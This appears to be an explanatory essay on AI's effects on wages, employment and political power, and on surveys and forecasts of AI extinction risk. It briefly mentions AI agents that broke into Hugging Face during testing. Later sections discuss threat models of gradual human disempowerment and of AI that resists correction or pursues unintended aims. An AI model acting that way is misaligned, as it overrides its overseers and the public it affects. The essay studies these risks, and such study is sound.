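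Governments could reserve far more work for humans by law. Korinek and Suh calculate that a government could keep wages growing by slowing automation, but if it tried to maximise wage growth, the country would eventually give up almost 100% of its potential output. Reserving only judgeships and a few other positions of authority would sacrifice much less output but employ far fewer people. Their pay would depend on how much voters wanted a person in charge, even if a machine could make better decisions.

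## What employment and adoption figures show

American employers still spend about $16 trillion a year on workers. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from everything the economy produces. The economy is worth about $33 trillion a year, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

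However, workers are on course in 2026 to receive less than half of the country's income for the first time since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that a narrower measure, covering nonfarm businesses, fell to 52.7%, the lowest since 1947. Economists whose models start from a share of about 60% use other definitions, such as ones that leave some taxes out of total income.

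After inflation, hourly pay rose 0.7% over the year, but productivity, or output per hour, rose faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth at 2.1%, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and revised it to 2.4% in December. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, which is faster than in the previous business cycle (1.5%) but close to the average since 1947 (2.2%). If machines were replacing people throughout the economy, productivity would probably be growing much faster than average.

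The latest quarter looks more like automation, with output growing at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours worked did not grow. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and the last quarter with faster productivity growth was the third quarter of 2020, when businesses were reopening after the first pandemic lockdowns.

### Why the workers' share can fall without AI

Most of the fall in the labor share came before modern AI. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that the share in the Bureau's series hovered around 63% in the late twentieth century and began a long decline in the early 2000s. By June 2026 it had fallen only 1.6 percentage points since the pandemic. Haver Analytics, a data company that adjusts the measure for taxes, finds a fall from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, and ChatGPT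 came out only in November 2022. Haver Analytics adds that the further fall many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet".

Economists have several explanations for the long decline, including older kinds of automation, higher profit margins and the rise of "superstar" firms. Suppose one retailer pays 70% of its income to staff and a rival pays 40%. If they split the market equally, workers receive 55% of the industry's income. If the rival grows to three quarters of the market, workers receive 47.5%, although neither company has changed how it works. The New York Fed's economists found that the recent fall happened within industries, not through business moving between them. That is consistent with both the superstar explanation and automation.

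The business cycle also affects workers' share of national income, which usually falls during a recovery. The New York Fed's economists found that the decline since the pandemic resembles those in recoveries before 2000. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) points to workers' loss of the bargaining power they briefly gained when employers struggled to find staff during the pandemic.

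Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (*'I don't think there's a floor'*, 2026) that the productivity gains behind the fall in workers' share mostly predate the AI boom and came from a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring and capital spending. He thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated profits in fewer companies. If so, AI may already be lowering workers' share without replacing any workers, because a chip company can make large profits with few employees.

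Some of the alarm also comes from treating all income other than pay as money for shareholders. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) compares how much different kinds of income grew between early 2015 and early 2026. Wages and salaries rose 68%, and dividends and interest rose 52%. Taxes on production and imports rose 87%, and rental income rose 92%, though that includes the rent homeowners notionally pay themselves. But the profits that companies kept rose 168%, and those belong to shareholders, so Long's figures do not show that capital has gained less than labour.

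### How many people use AI, and how much

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The survey counts businesses equally, so a café with five staff counts as much as a bank with fifty thousand. Gallup surveys employees instead, and in the third quarter of 2026, 53% said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

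Companies that use AI do not necessarily profit from it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, 37% of the companies surveyed said AI had had some effect on their operating profit, the same proportion as before. The question does not measure the size of the effect, and managers may find it hard to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed that year.

Spending on AI has grown much faster than any of these measures. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to the company's November securities filing. This is partly because spending also rises when existing customers use more AI. A software company that replaces one chatbot subscription with a thousand AI agents still counts as one business using AI. Employee surveys such as Gallup's don't cover agents either, so they will miss more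 and more of the heaviest use.

Anthropic's revenue, $68 billion a year from customers worldwide, equals about 0.4% of what American workers earn. Two more twelvefold increases would bring it to about $10 trillion. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but even 47% a quarter would multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. AI could also take over a lot of work while revenue stayed well below total wages, because AI can be far cheaper than people, as it was in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's trial of automated safety research.

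*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slide presentation of the argument, cites an older estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI but spent only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours on it. The resulting gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. At either end of the range, this implies that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it.

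### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates a study first published in August 2025. It uses records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much a language model could help with their tasks, then compares employment in those groups since ChatGPT's release.

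They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap.

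Employers caused the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them do the work themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience.

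Some critics blamed rising interest rates instead. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that rates do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. In the August update, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was still about 18 percentage points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

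Education is a more serious complication. When the researchers compared occupations with similar proportions of graduates, the gap shrank from 18 points to 9. When they also accounted for interest rates and working from home, it was 8 points, which could plausibly be due to chance. So something other than AI may have hurt young graduates' job prospects. But if AI is best at what people learn at university, adjusting for education would also remove part of AI's real effect. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and trends in exposed and less exposed jobs already differed somewhat before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

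### What happened at the firms that adopted AI

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reported that chatbots had hardly affected Danish workers. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) is a revised version. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and teaching, and linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024. This let them compare chatbot users with non-users in the same occupations, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

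Researchers found no effect on pay or hours among workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. These workers earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, but they had also earned more before chatbots existed, and the researchers allowed for that. The results were the same even for people who said that chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) said they spent the time saved on other tasks at work.

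Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Young workers' share of jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Even on the most pessimistic reading of the data, chatbot adoption could explain 0.14 points of that fall, less than a quarter.

The American and Danish results can both be correct because the studies make different comparisons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, without knowing which employers use AI, while Humlum and Vestergaard compare employers within the same occupations. If managers everywhere stopped hiring trainees because they expected AI to do the work soon, the drop would show up in the American comparison but not in the Danish one, because firms with and without chatbots would cut back equally. A general slump in graduate hiring unrelated to AI would produce the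 same pair of results.

The Danish study is the better test of what caused the decline, but its records end 18 months before the American ones and cover a period when AI mostly meant chatbots that answered questions. The American gap has widened since the Danish records ended. Neither study found that AI had lowered pay.

### Why factories took decades to gain from electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor expected effects like these to be slow. They distinguish three stages. Invention produces a new method, innovation turns it into useful products, and diffusion begins with early adopters and ends when whole organisations have adapted. Each stage has its own obstacles and kind of evidence, as the examples from Narayanan's slides illustrate.

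| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Researchers crowding into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Making a capable model reliable enough to sell | Trials of how much a product helps |
| Early adoption | People using AI to make simple apps | Learning to use it, safety | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms | Economic statistics |

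Their historical example is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, as the economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor, kept the shafts and gained little. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building and new habits, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

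The Danish survey fits this account. Employers had started training staff and checking AI's output, and workers had taken on new tasks, before anything changed in the pay records. Radiology fits it too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. Narayanan notes that official projections now show the profession growing for decades, apparently not because of anything radiologists do better than AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

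In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued again, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that a long chain of events separates a more capable model from its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They cite a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, as an example of how weakly capability predicts social effects. His forecast of AI in 2026 was "eerily accurate" about the technology but, as he later conceded, mostly wrong about its effects on society.

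Narayanan and Kapoor call this core argument a very weak claim. Adoption data can hardly refute it, since a long chain of events can still happen quickly. Their forecast that the effects will take decades is easier to test. Gallup's and McKinsey's figures fit that forecast fairly well so far, but Anthropic's revenue fits it less easily.

### Whether AI has to spread slowly

An AI agent can help a company adopt it, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign a factory. The agent can write the software that connects it to the company's old systems, operate programs that people already use, and teach the staff how to work with it. Customers also don't need a new building to use it. In Danish workplaces where the employer provided no encouragement, training or chatbots, about 40% of workers in jobs exposed to AI had still tried a chatbot at work.

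Even capable AI does not remove every obstacle to its own adoption. A hospital still has to decide who is liable for a wrong diagnosis, and a legislature may require a human signature. AI is therefore most likely to speed up its own adoption in fields like programming, where customers can test the result and few laws restrict its use. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take business from older ones that change slowly.

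Another reply is that AI can be dangerous before many people use it. AI companies are already using their own models to build better ones, which requires only a handful of companies to adopt AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested at the time. Whether a quarter or three quarters of American businesses use AI makes little difference to either danger.

The diffusion argument is stronger against the labour claim. A superintelligence in a laboratory could threaten people who had never heard of it, but it could not replace most accountants until their employers, clients or new competitors started using it. Slow adoption is therefore a better reason to expect jobs to last for some time than to expect people to stay in control of AI. However, if AI first improved greatly inside a few laboratories, the product that later spread through the economy would start out far more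 capable than today's.

### Horses in 1910

These figures cannot confirm or refute a claim about machines that can do all human work, because today's machines can do only part of it. In several models of full automation, wages rise while machines take over some tasks and collapse only when few are left for humans. Steady employment and rising pay in 2026 are therefore consistent with both sides' views. The gap among young workers is also inconclusive, even if AI caused all of it, because employers have automated junior jobs before and people found other work.

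The number of horses and mules in the United States was still rising in 1910, two years after Ford introduced the Model T, but it began to fall within about a decade. The number of horses was also rising in 1850, when railways were spreading, yet a prediction then that the working horse would disappear would have been badly wrong. Railways replaced horses on long journeys but created more work for them carrying goods to and from stations. An observer could not have told the two cases apart from these figures alone, and would have had to ask whether the new machine could also do the work that was left for horses.

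## Whether people who are not needed as workers keep political power

If machines did all the work, people could still vote to tax the machines' owners. But governments honour votes partly because they cannot run a country without its people's cooperation. In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and made a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor. The army's commanders would not fight the rebels, but millions of workers went on strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and he gave up after four days. If obedient AI had been running the power stations and the ministries, the strike might have achieved nothing.

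This is how the labour claim could help make the governance claim true, even if no AI rebels. Regulation requires somebody in power who wants to enforce rules for the public's benefit. An inspector might understand an AI system well and be able to shut it down, but that would not help people whom the inspector's superiors could safely ignore.

### Three systems that depend on people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. As AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for them, anyone who keeps people involved will tend to lose out to rivals who don't.

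People influence what companies make by spending the money they earn. If wages dwindle, companies will sell more to whoever still has money, including investors, governments and other companies. Managers will also leave more decisions about what to buy and build to AI, so people will lose influence as employees as well as customers.

The argument about culture is less obvious. A community whose beliefs stopped its members from working or raising children would eventually die out, so the cultures that lasted were ones that let people do both. AI would weaken that limit, because AI-written books, songs and conversation could spread ideas that harmed the people who adopted them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique of the paper, accepts this point but rejects much of the rest.

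*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests how the change might begin. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with other people who have assistants. Some of those people will let the assistant distort their view of the facts or their judgement of what matters. If they still outcompete others because they work faster, a growing share of the economy's important work will reflect human values poorly, even though a person approved it.

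A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and they can refuse. A state that taxed AI companies, ran its offices with software and fought with autonomous weapons would need people much less. Politicians might remain formally in charge while AI drafted the laws, advised on them and carried them out. AI could also give governments more influence over what people believe, which would make it harder for people to organise.

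Kulveit and colleagues expect the three changes to speed one another up. Voters might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on lobbying and advertising to win looser rules, and then replace more people. The feedback can also work in voters' favor, since well-paid voters can elect governments that protect their pay. The argument therefore depends on competition being strong enough to push all three systems in the harmful direction.

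### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after people for two reasons. People bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that can do all the work would remove the first reason. Governments and companies would then lose their incentive to invest in people, which Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse.

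Suppose a year of school costs the government $15,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $100,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $30,000, twice what it spent. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $10,000, the government gets back $3,000 and loses $12,000. Parents may want schooling just as much as before, but the government no longer has a financial reason to provide it.

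Voters could insist that the state fund schools even if it no longer needs workers. Drago and Laine worry that a country that did so would fall behind its rivals, because money spent on its people would not go into better AI. Dafoe similarly notes that workers and liberal institutions did well over the past two centuries, but arguably only because they complemented the new technologies, both in the economy and in war.

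Companies' need for customers may not keep the public from going broke. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) presents an economic model in which AI replaces skilled workers, demand for mass-produced goods falls, and the owners of capital suffer too. Owners as a group therefore have a reason to keep people solvent, but each company can still gain by cutting its own payroll, since its staff are a tiny fraction of its customers. Drago and Laine add that the economy could turn to serving the goals of the powerful, such as settling Mars, with companies trading mostly among themselves.

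If rich countries began to depend on AI companies as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and about 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

### What oil states show

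Drago and Laine base the curse on rentier states, which live mainly on income from a natural resource. Such states often neglect their people, but outcomes vary enormously. They cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were autocracies with resource income of slightly over $8,000 a head. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

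Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy off their people with welfare. Oman's sultan, for example, was fighting a rebellion when he came to power in 1970. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and put down uprisings with drones. A ruler could also stop providing welfare once the threat had passed.

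*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the tokens (units of text) that AI systems process, overstates its case by listing Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Oman's child mortality is too low to fit that description. Oman is better evidence that people can become healthier and richer without gaining any means of removing their ruler.

Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. Its elected governments control an oil fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norway had been a stable democracy with a competent civil service for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti that found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. On this evidence, today's democracies have a good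 chance of staying democratic. However, Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil and still needs its people to work.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared resource-rich countries with their own pasts, in some cases as far back as 1800, and found no general tendency for resources to make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, after governments took over oil production from foreign companies and kept far more of the money. If they are right, the timing supports Drago and Laine's argument, because rulers began to need taxpayers less at that point.

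The Gulf states pose a different problem for the theory. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, yet they have no vote, and the authorities can deport those who cause trouble. Being useful therefore gives people power only if they can safely withhold their work. Citizens of both countries live comfortably on the state's oil and gas money, and they cannot vote their rulers out either.

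### Conscription and the vote

Military service is a second test. Drago and Laine describe how scarce, expensive bronze weapons favoured small elites in chariots, until cheap iron let rulers arm whole infantries. Power then spread more widely and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could reverse this by letting a government fight without a citizen army.

Modern history offers some support. In 1918, after two years of conscription, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, servicemen aged 19 or over, and many women over 30. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds for Vietnam.

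Other countries fit the pattern poorly. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 but did not elect a national parliament until 1906. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without asking them to fight. India adopted universal suffrage in 1950 and has never had conscription. The need for soldiers seems to have helped some groups win the vote, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient.

People may find it easier to keep the vote than to win it. In the United States, 18-year-olds have kept the vote since the draft ended in 1973, which is encouraging, but they have also continued to work and pay taxes. Every modern democracy so far has needed its citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

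### Keeping power without working

Retired people have a great deal of political influence. They vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. But their countries still depend on workers, who expect to grow old too and can strike to protect pensions. In 1995 French railway staff stopped the trains for about three weeks, and the government dropped its plan to make public employees work longer for their pensions. Retired people are good evidence that people can keep influence without working while elections decide who governs, but not that elections would still decide this if nobody worked.

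*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, answers worries about disempowerment by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They would keep that power legally, but its effect would depend on the officials and police who carry out court rulings, and some of those might be AI systems.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave Wiblin two English examples of people who lost out despite strong legal rights. Aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings began with absolute power and ended as figureheads. But the kings lost power partly through force. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled an invasion in 1688. The royal family also kept great wealth after losing political power.

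People might also own the AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if wages vanish and AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners of capital, who can have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned money, governments could tax it heavily. This is a good answer to the claim that everybody would lose economic power, but most people would still be at risk of losing it. The poorer half of American households owns only about 1% of the country's shares. People who live on investments also could not go back to work if the government seized their assets.

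According to the critique, power is therefore likely to concentrate in a few hands. By its estimate, all humans losing power even though developers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Only a few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the most powerful governments, and honest AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose control, so they seem unlikely to compete until none of them has any power left.

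One reply is that leaders control their organisations less than it seems. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King does not decide how it spends its money. Similarly, an AI system that faithfully served a ministry might not serve the minister. This argument makes it conceivable, but not likely, that humans would lose all control, because leaders who saw it coming could still change the AI's instructions.

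AI could also help ordinary people watch their rulers. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines citizens using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, work that now takes time and expertise. But he also imagines the state using AI to watch its citizens, as in George Orwell's *1984*. Political groups have already begun to use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters, and Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, thinks this undermines democracy.

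Each of these protections depends on whose interests the AI serves, because an AI system perfectly aligned with its owner can still help that owner ignore everyone else.

| Protection | If AI faithfully serves its owners | If AI pursues aims nobody intended |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and constitutions | Hold if the people or AI systems that enforce the law put it above their owner's or employer's orders | Fail wherever AI carries out the decisions |
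| Owning AI or shares | Works for large owners; everyone else relies on taxes and welfare | Owners keep the legal title but may lose control |
| AI advisers for citizens | Work if they answer to the citizen and not to the company that sells them | Citizens cannot trust the advice |

Public resistance depends less on alignment, at least while soldiers and police are people. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička objects that the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas real societies argue, organise and fight back. Jedlička expects serious conflict could begin before AI can do what people fear, because people act on what they think is coming. The idea is spreading, and in October it reached a mass audience through CBS News' *The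 AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

This is probably the best objection to the idea that the decline would be quiet and unopposed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and suggests leaving most of the work until later, when people will understand the problem better and have more capable AI to help. But people may have less bargaining power by then, because they can threaten to strike only while somebody needs their work. *Position* therefore argues that governments should pass its tax before they lose the incentive to do so.

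### Survival without control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. This could happen without anyone dying, so it is an existential risk only on the broad definition, which also covers a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Kulveit and colleagues think it could also lead to extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes resources that might be used for something else if the economy were not run for their benefit.

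People delegate decisions all the time, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats this as an existential danger only if it is permanent, meaning that people also lose every realistic means of taking the decisions back. A bad government that voters could remove in ten years would therefore not count, even if AI made nearly all its decisions.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand over control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, and compares human decision-making in a world of superintelligence to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Rost would answer that even a benevolent ruler dominates people who cannot overrule it. The two views are compatible if people can take control back, but to do that they must keep some power that does not depend on the AI's goodwill.

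It is unclear whether permanent rule by a small group would count as an existential catastrophe. Humanity would still be in charge in a sense, and the rulers might use humanity's potential well. But past oligarchies fell partly because soldiers changed sides or subjects stopped cooperating. Rulers with obedient AI would depend less on soldiers and subjects, so most people might never regain a say in their future.

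## Surveys, forecasts and the effects of talking about extinction

The typical AI researcher puts the chance that AI will end or permanently cripple humanity at about 5% or 10%, depending on how the question is worded. Surveys show how much experts disagree and how far the public shares their worries, but they can't show whether these estimates are right, because nobody has observed a superintelligence. Some shorter-range forecasts can already be compared with what happened, which gives an idea of how well people predict AI.

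### How wording changes the answer

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers. The 2,778 participants had published at six leading venues. One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a few people gave very high answers.

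Other participants answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. An outcome with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same outcome with any cause, so naming the cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

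Wording had an even larger effect on dates. When AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, but when it asked about automating every occupation, the forecast was a 50% chance by 2116. Those answers are hard to reconcile unless a job is much more than a set of tasks.

The results also depend on who answers. Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited took part, and the rest may have thought differently. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underestimate how robust the survey's method is. Selection was much stronger at a public event on AI and existential risk at Harvard, where the audience answered a similar question before the event began. Their median answer was around 50%, compared with the researchers' 5%. The organisers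 had also added a note about AI being "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space, so selection does not explain the whole difference.

### Median dates of 2050 and 2047

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

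Those dates assume that such AI arrives this century. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that it existed, and the median was 80%. An expert who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance at about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 50% by about 2057. The milestone is also less demanding than superintelligence, since a system could beat nine in ten lawyers without greatly exceeding the best one.

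Asking what a panel will agree on can also cause confusion, because a 30% chance that AI advances rapidly is not the same as expecting 30% of the panel to say that it did. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report after a critic explained a similar error.

The same survey partly supports both sides of the debate over whether AI is a normal technology. Experts gave an average chance of 35% that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison. But they gave another 35% to a larger effect, including 11% to a change on the scale of the rise of humans.

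### Anthropic's staff and everyone else

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its employees and American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults.

| Belief or experience | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
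| Share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 (average) | 28% | 75% |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The growth figures come from putting each person's answers into an economic model by Korinek and colleagues. Even the public's answers imply growth at more than twice the usual US rate.

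The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. In both, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the disagreement is mostly about how fast AI will improve. AI company staff may know better because they use the most advanced models every day. But people who expect little from AI seldom take jobs at AI companies, and many employees own shares that will be worth more if their forecasts are right. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

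Some of the gap comes from the method. The public could answer "don't know", but the researchers dropped those answers, according to a Korean summary of the study (Park, 2026, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*). They made up 12% to 21% of the total, depending on the question, and counting them would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. The public sample also came from an online panel that people choose to join.

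A person could consistently accept both the staff's optimism about 2030 and the outside panel's date of 2050, because one brilliant discovery is a much lower bar than beating professionals in every office job.

### What worries the public

In a poll of 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was moving too fast, 8% said it was moving too slowly and about a quarter thought the pace was right. More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) said it was moving too fast. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

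About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could agree with either without giving anything up, so the comparison with other goals is more informative. Only about half rated innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. None of these answers shows that respondents believe AI will cause extinction, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be thinking of electricity bills or a child's homework.

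When people can choose among many dangers of AI, they put job losses first. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov in November and December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, 64% worried that people would lose jobs to AI. Respondents were also more concerned about others misusing AI, such as for crime or surveillance, than about AI escaping control, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026). Only 15% trusted AI companies to govern what they had built. These results suggest that the public takes the threat to jobs more seriously than the threat of uncontrollable AI, but wants someone other than the companies in charge in either case.

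### How well people have predicted AI

The people whose forecasts appear in these surveys have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

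| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | About 3 hours long by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
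| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | 2026 |

The last forecast comes from the newest round of the AI Impacts survey, which questioned more than 1,000 researchers. Their forecast was about 28 years too late for an event that happened less than two years after they made it.

Todd's scorecard is not a random sample of predictions, and its entries are not independent. In early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent burst of progress would last. It did, so everyone who had predicted a return to the older trend was wrong about several tests at once. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now. That contrast is a reason to distrust slow forecasts of AI's capabilities more than slow forecasts of its economic effects. The panel's forecast of 2050 falls between the two, because it concerns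 what AI could do in every office job, and much of that work is harder to score than a mathematics test.

In the same 2022 tournament where superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning mathematics gold by 2025, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. AI experts in the tournament said 3%. The superforecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but that doesn't directly show that their extinction estimate was wrong. Whether it casts doubt on the estimate depends on how they arrived at it.

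Suppose a forecaster saw a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2100 and a 2% chance that it would then kill everyone, for an overall risk of 0.4%. Becoming certain that superintelligence is coming would raise the overall risk to 2%. Further progress on tests could raise it beyond that only if the forecaster also raised the 2% estimate. An earlier arrival might justify doing so, since people would have less time to prepare. But that estimate depends mostly on whether AI will have aims its makers did not intend and can resist correction, which mathematics scores do not measure.

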